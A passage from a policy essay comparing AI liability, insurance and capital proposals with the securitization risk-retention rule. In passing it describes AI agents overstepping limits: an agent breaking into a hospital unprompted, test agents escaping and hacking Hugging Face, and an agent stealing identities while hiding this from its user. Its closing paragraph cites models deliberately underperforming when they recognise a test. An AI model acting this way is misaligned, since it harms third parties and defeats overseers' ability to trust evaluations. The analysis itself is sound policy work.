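The earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes giving frontier developers the kind of liability that nuclear plant operators have. This liability would apply only to events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would have to pay whether or not it had been careless, and victims could not claim from anyone else. The law would cap the developer's total liability and require it to carry insurance.

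Making the developer the only defendant would reduce litigation and let insurers put their money behind one policy instead of spreading it across every company in the chain. Trout also cited research suggesting that deployers can do less to prevent harm as models act more independently. But a deployer that ignored warnings or switched off safeguards would face no claim from the victims. The proposal is therefore most convincing for disasters that deployers could have done little to prevent.

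The cap makes the developer's stake a first-loss share. Trout argued that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful, because they would already have taken the precautions available to them, and would only make them do less. But doing less may be the right response to a risk that no precaution can remove.

Insurers could not cover a $200 billion cap on their own. Trout (2025) estimated that no company has more than $20 billion of cover, so at least $180 billion would have to come from the developer's own assets or the government. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposed covering large losses in layers, starting with compulsory private insurance, then an industry-funded pool, and finally federal reinsurance.

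| Proposal | Who pays, and how much | Form of the developer's stake | Can the developer pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weil: compulsory insurance | The insurer up to a limit set by government; the developer pays its share of the cost and anything above the limit | First-loss or proportional, depending on the cost-sharing terms | Yes, it must insure most of it |
| Friedman: shared residual liability | The responsible developer until its money runs out, then all the others | First-loss for the responsible developer; proportional for the others | Yes, to an insurer or a mutual |
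| Trout (2025): a mutual | The mutual, for about $2 billion or more | Roughly proportional, and covering other members' losses too | Yes, to other members, but not to its own captive |
| Trout (2024): the nuclear model | The developer and its insurer, up to a cap of perhaps $200 billion | First-loss | Yes, to an insurer; victims cannot claim from deployers |

None of these proposals has an equivalent of the rule's ban on hedging. They would let developers transfer much of the risk to an insurer or a group of rivals, and they rely on that insurer or group to demand precautions in return.

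### The case for shielding developers

Ball thinks making developers pay for their customers' misuse is a mistake, because AI is a basic technology, like electricity or the telephone network, on which nearly everything else will run. If a fraudster telephones thousands of victims, they can't sue the phone company. The law holds a power company liable if it neglects its lines and starts a fire, but not for what its customers do with the electricity. Ball argued that forcing a developer to pay for every misuse of a general-purpose intelligence would be close to charging it for the harms of civilization.

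Ball also doubts that courts would set good standards. Judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first rules, in whatever cases reached them, and one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. Victims receive only about half of the money from American injury suits, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. If a developer released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, a court could always find that a company with a closed model had taken more precautions. Even a rule that made developers liable only for carelessness might therefore make open developers pay for everything in practice.

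Ball proposed a voluntary certification scheme in place of these suits. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers every year. A developer that earned a certificate could not be sued for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would still be liable for harm from its own use of a model, including if a model escaped during testing and injured someone.

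Ball anticipated that developers might all choose the most lenient auditor. If the commission revoked an auditor's licence, every developer it had certified would lose protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. This gives developers a stake in each other's conduct, as in Friedman's plan, although they would lose a legal defence rather than pay a share of the damages. Weil objects that the commission would need enough expertise to second-guess the auditors, and a government with that expertise would have less need for them.

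Ball also offered a weaker version in which the developer would either lose its protection or keep only a presumption of reasonable care, which victims could try to rebut, once damage passed a threshold such as $500 million. This is the opposite of a first-loss share, because the developer would escape the smaller losses and face the larger ones, which it is least likely to be able to pay in full.

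The comparison with telephones works best when a person deliberately misuses a model. It fits the invoice example less well, because the agent broke into the hospital without anyone telling it to, and a telephone doesn't act unprompted. Whether Ball's shield would cover such a case depends on whether a court would call it misuse.

California's SB 813 would have created a similar bargain, shielding developers from injury suits if they met the standards of a private organization accredited by the state attorney general. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, backed the bill, which failed in the 2026 session. Weil objects that a shielded developer needs to do only what earns the shield, while a liable one has a reason to look for any cheap way to prevent harm. Barney Frank made much the same objection to the mortgage exemption.

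Connecticut's 2026 pilot scheme lets the state approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a developer defend itself in court but would not block a lawsuit.

### Where US policy stands

The Trump administration has rejected a liability shield for AI developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in September 2026 that the idea was "good business for them, bad business for the American people" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He also held OpenAI's management responsible for an incident in which agents undergoing a test broke out and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ball's shield would not have protected OpenAI in that case either, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

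Even without a liability shield for developers, it is unclear who would have to pay. Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, but legal experts told Eastland that it may not be strong enough to hold anyone accountable for what agents do. An administration task force warned developers on October 9 that they must disclose incidents and remedy the harm, but it didn't specify the consequences if they don't.

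Strict liability would remove the argument over whether a developer had been careful enough. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, reported growing support for it in October, but warned that it might not work and could discourage open-source development. It might also lead AI companies to enter their customers' businesses, presumably because a developer liable for what deployers do would rather control the product itself.

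The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It was one of three bills that had become the main proposals by December, none of which would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). An earlier draft, from September, would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

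The draft addresses the situation of the hospital in the example, which has no contract with anyone and may struggle to show which company was at fault. But a clear right to sue the developer would change its behaviour only if it could pay and could not recover the cost from its deployers. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, and Congress has not passed any of the three bills.

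## Does the comparison with securitization hold?

Under the retention rule, investors can still bear 95 percent of the losses on a pool of loans. They chose to buy the securities, and those who take more risk earn a higher return. The hospital in the earlier example did not choose to take on the risk, and nobody paid it to do so.

### Who bears the other 95 percent?

Customers harmed by a model can switch to a competitor or demand compensation. Outsiders have no such leverage, so Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, expects companies to spend too little on protecting them unless the law makes the companies pay. Trout reached a similar conclusion from the economic literature on accidents. Competition already pushes developers to fix faults that annoy customers, such as made-up answers, so liability adds less for those faults than for accidents that hurt outsiders.

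Strangers harmed by AI have not consented to the risk. This strengthens the case for making developers pay, but it weakens the case for a share as small as 5 percent. Investors who think a sponsor's stake is too small can refuse to buy or ask for a higher yield. Strangers can do neither, so the developer's stake would have to provide all the pressure to limit risk.

The 5 percent share is a minimum for sponsors, who could otherwise sell all of the risk. Developers can already be liable for the full amount of the damage, so a law that set their share at 5 percent would cap their liability. The developer would owe $2.5 million of the hospital's $50 million in damage. Since the deployer had only $5 million, the hospital would collect $7.5 million from the two companies, even if the developer could have paid the whole amount.

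The comparison still holds despite this objection if the 5 percent applies after a court has decided how much the developer owes, as courts do now. The law would bar the developer from passing on more than 95 percent of that amount through insurance and indemnities. The hospital could still claim $50 million, but the developer would have to pay at least $2.5 million of it from its own money.

Some proposals would make the developer's starting share larger. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases such as one where a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides this from the user. Victims would have to show that the conduct would be unlawful if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended it or could have foreseen it. The developer would then owe all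 the damages. If the developer's share were capped at 5 percent, those victims would have nobody to pay the other 95 percent.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

A sponsor has seen the loan files, and investors can do little after the sale to make a borrower repay. A developer also knows things that its customers don't, such as how the model behaved in testing. But the deployer decides what to use the model for, and often knows far more than the developer about the dangers of that use.

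Economists generally want liability to fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. In *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* (The Regulatory Review), Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute applied this test to a Senate bill. The bill would have made AI providers liable when customers used their tools to break securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Solowey pointed out that a brokerage already has a compliance team. Even an amateur investor could probably get legal advice about one planned activity more cheaply than a developer could guard against every possible violation.

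The answer changes when every copy of a model has the same fault. Suppose 10,000 companies deploy an agent that occasionally breaks into other firms' computers. Each could spend $5,000 a year on monitoring it, or $50 million a year in total, while the developer could retrain the model once for $20 million. The developer is then the least-cost avoider. Weil says developers can, for example, change a system's basic design and test it at length in-house before release. Few deployers could do either.

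A partial share makes most sense when both the developer and the deployer can reduce the risk. If one bears the whole loss, the other has little reason to do its part, whether that means fixing the model or heeding the developer's warnings. Splitting the loss gives each some reason to act, though a 5 percent share would give the developer only a weak one.

Developers may also fail to foresee what their models will do, much as banks failed to foresee their losses in 2008. Weil has argued that a rule against carelessness can't deal with such cases, because a court can't name the precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replied in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that releasing the model despite the risk can itself be careless, just as it is careless to sell a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to take. On either view, a developer that can't remove a risk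 can still delay the release or limit who gets access. Similarly, a sponsor that can't assess a loan can leave it out of the pool.

### Proving the loss

When a borrower stops paying, the company that collects the payments records a default, and the sponsor's share loses value without anyone going to court. Sponsors can hide losses for a while by changing loan terms or buying bad loans out of the pool, but it is still clear which loan failed.

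AI harms can be much harder to trace. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, gave the example of an attacker who uses an AI tool to find a flaw in some software and write malicious code. The victim may never learn what part AI played. (This is Daniel Schwarcz, an insurance-law scholar, not the Steven Schwarcz who criticised Dodd-Frank.)

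A victim who can identify the model usually has to show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. If the developer skipped a safety test, for example, the victim must show that the test would have prevented the harm, perhaps by delaying the release. Ramakrishnan expects courts to relax this standard of proof because they have done so before, notably for people with cancers caused by asbestos.

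Any remaining difficulty of proof reduces what the developer pays. If victims can trace only 10 percent of the harm a developer causes back to it, the developer will pay for only that 10 percent, even if it is fully liable on paper. If it were liable for only 5 percent of the traceable harm, it would pay for 0.5 percent of the total.

The developer can also influence the size of the discount. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of how customers use it. If it publishes the weights instead, victims will often find it harder to show that an attacker used that model. Ramakrishnan warned that the need to prove causation can therefore reward the riskier form of release.

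### When the harm is larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. The table shows what an uninsured developer with $100 billion in assets would pay for a $20 billion accident and a $1 trillion disaster under three rules.

| | Full liability | 5 percent proportional share | $5 billion first-loss share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for $20 billion of harm | $20 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion |
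| Cost of one more dollar of harm | $1 | 5 cents | Nothing |
| Payment for $1 trillion of harm | $100 billion | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Cost of one more dollar of harm | Nothing | 5 cents | Nothing |

For the $20 billion accident, full liability gives the best incentive, because the developer saves a dollar for every dollar of harm it prevents. With the first-loss share, the developer would save nothing by reducing the harm from $20 billion to $10 billion. But it would save $5 billion by avoiding the accident altogether, five times what it would save with the proportional share.

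Full liability for the $1 trillion disaster would take all of the developer's assets, and so would full liability for a $400 billion disaster. The developer therefore has no financial reason to limit the harm to $400 billion. If it were liable for only 5 percent, limiting the harm to that level would save it $30 billion, because its share would not use up its assets until the harm reached $2 trillion.

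But the smaller share gives a developer less reason to take precautions that make a disaster less likely. Suppose the $1 trillion disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening, and the developer could halve that chance for $400 million. A fully liable developer would save an average of $500 million, so it would pay for the precaution. A developer with a 5 percent share would save only $250 million, so it would not. Suppose instead that a $200 million shutdown system would leave the chance at 1 percent but limit the harm to $400 billion. The fully liable developer would save nothing, while the developer with the 5 percent share would save an average of $300 million. A developer with the first-loss share would buy neither precaution.

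Combining the two rules would make both precautions worthwhile. A developer that owed all of the first $50 billion of harm and 5 percent of the rest would pay $97.5 billion for the $1 trillion disaster, and $30 billion less if it limited the damage to $400 billion. But victims of a $100 billion accident would receive only $52.5 billion from a developer that could have paid them in full.

None of these rules depends on how careful the developer was, just as a sponsor loses money on bad loans however well it checked them. Ramakrishnan argued that excusing careful developers from liability works better when the harm could exceed their assets. In one example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A $10 million safety programme would reduce its probability from 2 percent to 1 percent, a $50 million programme to 0.5 percent, and a $200 million programme to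 0.1 percent.

If the developer must pay however careful it was, it will choose the $10 million programme, because the next one costs $40 million more and reduces its expected losses by only $25 million. If a court would excuse it for running the $50 million programme, it will upgrade, because doing so removes all $50 million of its expected losses. But if the court would excuse it only for running the $200 million programme, it will choose the $10 million programme, because it won't spend another $190 million to save $50 million.

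Liability can also encourage recklessness after a disaster. Ramakrishnan pointed out that a developer expecting a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it might gamble on building something profitable enough to save the company.

How many developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm. In 2025 Trout thought a $20 billion bill was extremely unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but could plausibly bankrupt several AI startups, whose main assets were their software and staff. The most successful startups might be able to raise the money from investors.

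### When passing on the risk makes a company more careful

The retention rule bans hedging, but the usual remedy for a judgment-proof company is to make it buy insurance. Suppose a company with $5 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. Without insurance, it would lose an average of $50 million a year, because it can't lose more than its $5 billion. An annual premium that exactly covered the expected harm would be $200 million. If the company halved the risk and the insurer could verify this, the premium would fall by $100 million, whereas without insurance the company would save only $25 million. Insurance would therefore give the company four times as much reason to be careful, even though the insurer would bear all of the risk.

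As under Weil's insurance plan, this depends on what the insurer can verify. Trout reviewed the evidence and found that insurance seems to reduce catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills, but sometimes makes routine pollution worse. Insurers tend to make more effort when a few customers each have a very large policy. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums based on the inspections.

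Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. In 2012 the US government hoped that insurers would work out which defences stopped attacks and offer discounts to companies that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, reported that most insurers instead relied on questionnaires, which couldn't show whether a company had set up its defences properly. These insurers based premiums on revenue and industry, so better security did little to lower a company's premium. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI, which is even harder to assess. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* likewise warned that insurers can't see which models their clients run or whether those clients have the safety controls they claim.

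Sharkey and Abraham are more optimistic in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*. They expect AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did, from a small business into one worth $16.5 billion in the United States. The growth of cyber insurance is evidence that insurers can sell such cover, which Schwarcz and Wolff don't deny, but it isn't evidence that the cover makes anyone safer.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replied to Schwarcz and Wolff that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and require certain security measures. Trout also argued that crude pricing has some value, because a developer whose premium depends on its size pays more as it deploys its models more widely. That would discourage reckless growth, but it wouldn't reward a developer for being safer than a rival of the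 same size.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Cyber insurers compete for many customers, and Trout's framework predicts that they will invest less in prevention than a specialist that insures only a handful of frontier developers. The record of cyber insurance is therefore a strong reason not to rely on ordinary insurers to make deployers careful. It is weaker evidence against the specialist insurer that Trout wants, but such an insurer would have no track record with AI.

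Requiring developers to pay a small share of each claim themselves might help where insurers can't see what developers are doing. Trout noted that even small deductibles can change behaviour a lot, but the evidence cited for this came from health insurance, and a patient paying part of a medical bill is very different from a corporation.

### Turning AI risk into a security

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes on to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposed that AI developers do the same. A shell company, similar to the trust in a securitization, would hold the investors' cash, and the developers would pay the investors 10 to 14 percent of that amount a year. If a defined catastrophe happened, the cash would pay for damage and the investors would lose it. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could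 support $350 million to $500 million of cover.

The proposal doesn't specify a share of the risk that developers must keep. At first they would keep nearly all of it in a large accident, because a $500 million bond would cover only 2.5 percent of a $20 billion loss. The bond's effect on their incentives would depend on which losses it covered. If it paid the first $500 million, it would relieve developers of losses that the largest could easily afford. If it paid only after a developer had run out of money, it would help victims but barely change that developer's incentive to take care.

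The AI Frontiers proposal would create a further incentive by linking each developer's payments to an independent index of its safety practices, much as a credit rating affects what a borrower pays. Developers might then pressure whoever compiled the index, as issuers pressured rating agencies before 2008.

The retention rule would be easy to copy here. A regulator could require each developer to buy 5 percent of the bond that covered it and keep that stake unhedged. But on a $500 million bond, the stake would be only $25 million, which would hardly matter to a company with $100 billion in assets.

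### When looking for risks creates evidence

A sponsor benefits from checking loans because it can drop the ones with problems from the pool, but a developer that finds a danger in its model may be worse off. Ramakrishnan argued that the developer's test results could help victims prove that the model harmed them and that the company knew about the risk, which could lead to punitive damages. The developer could use the same results to show that it had been careful, but it might still decide that it was safer not to test.

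This is a serious objection to relying on liability, because the companies that would be liable have much of the expertise needed to discover the risks of frontier AI. Insurance can add to the problem. Schwarcz and Wolff found that after a cyberattack, the lawyers provided by insurers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, in case the information comes up in court. This makes it harder for the insurers to learn which safeguards work.

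Trout proposes combining disclosure laws with strict liability, so that companies gain less by hiding their mistakes. Ramakrishnan considers strict liability at most a partial solution. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, but evidence that the model caused the harm would become more damaging to the developer. Reducing the developer's share to 5 percent wouldn't solve the problem. The developer would pay a twentieth as much because of an incriminating test result, but it would also save only a twentieth as much if the test helped it prevent harm, and the test would cost the same.

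Ramakrishnan suggested that lawmakers could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm. After a catastrophe, directors could also be personally liable if their company had not employed independent investigators. But Ramakrishnan doubted these changes would be enough, and concluded that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and give outsiders the power to check that they do.

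### Capital buffers

Bank capital rules offer another model for AI. Under Basel III, the international standards that followed the financial crisis, banks with riskier assets must fund more of their business with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A similar rule could require AI developers to hold more capital if their models could cause more harm. A developer with $5 billion that had to raise another $15 billion could pay for a $20 billion accident, and would have four times as much to lose.

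According to Trout, some economic theory favours requiring companies to hold assets if they mainly control how likely an accident is, and requiring insurance if they mainly control how severe it would be. But Trout doubted that money alone would change much in this industry. Trout guessed that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash, given how much they think is at stake in the race to build advanced AI.

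*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows the structure of the bank rules but requires safety controls instead of money. The proposal covers models that developers use inside their own companies. Riskier models would face more independent audits and tighter limits on network access, tool use and how quickly the company can deploy them.

Three measures would determine how strict the controls are. The first multiplies the computing power used to train the model by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many systems and users it could affect. The second counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving more weight to hours from independent testers and testers with deeper access. The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Controls would also tighten across the industry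 when AI capabilities were advancing unusually fast.

These controls would apply before anyone was hurt, so they wouldn't depend on whether a victim could prove the cause of an injury or a developer could pay for it. But they would give developers a reason to improve their scores and no stake in dangers the scores missed. The exemption for qualified mortgages has the same weakness. Mehta describes some of the weights as placeholders, and cites evidence that some models deliberately underperform when they recognise a test, which could make the scores themselves unreliable.
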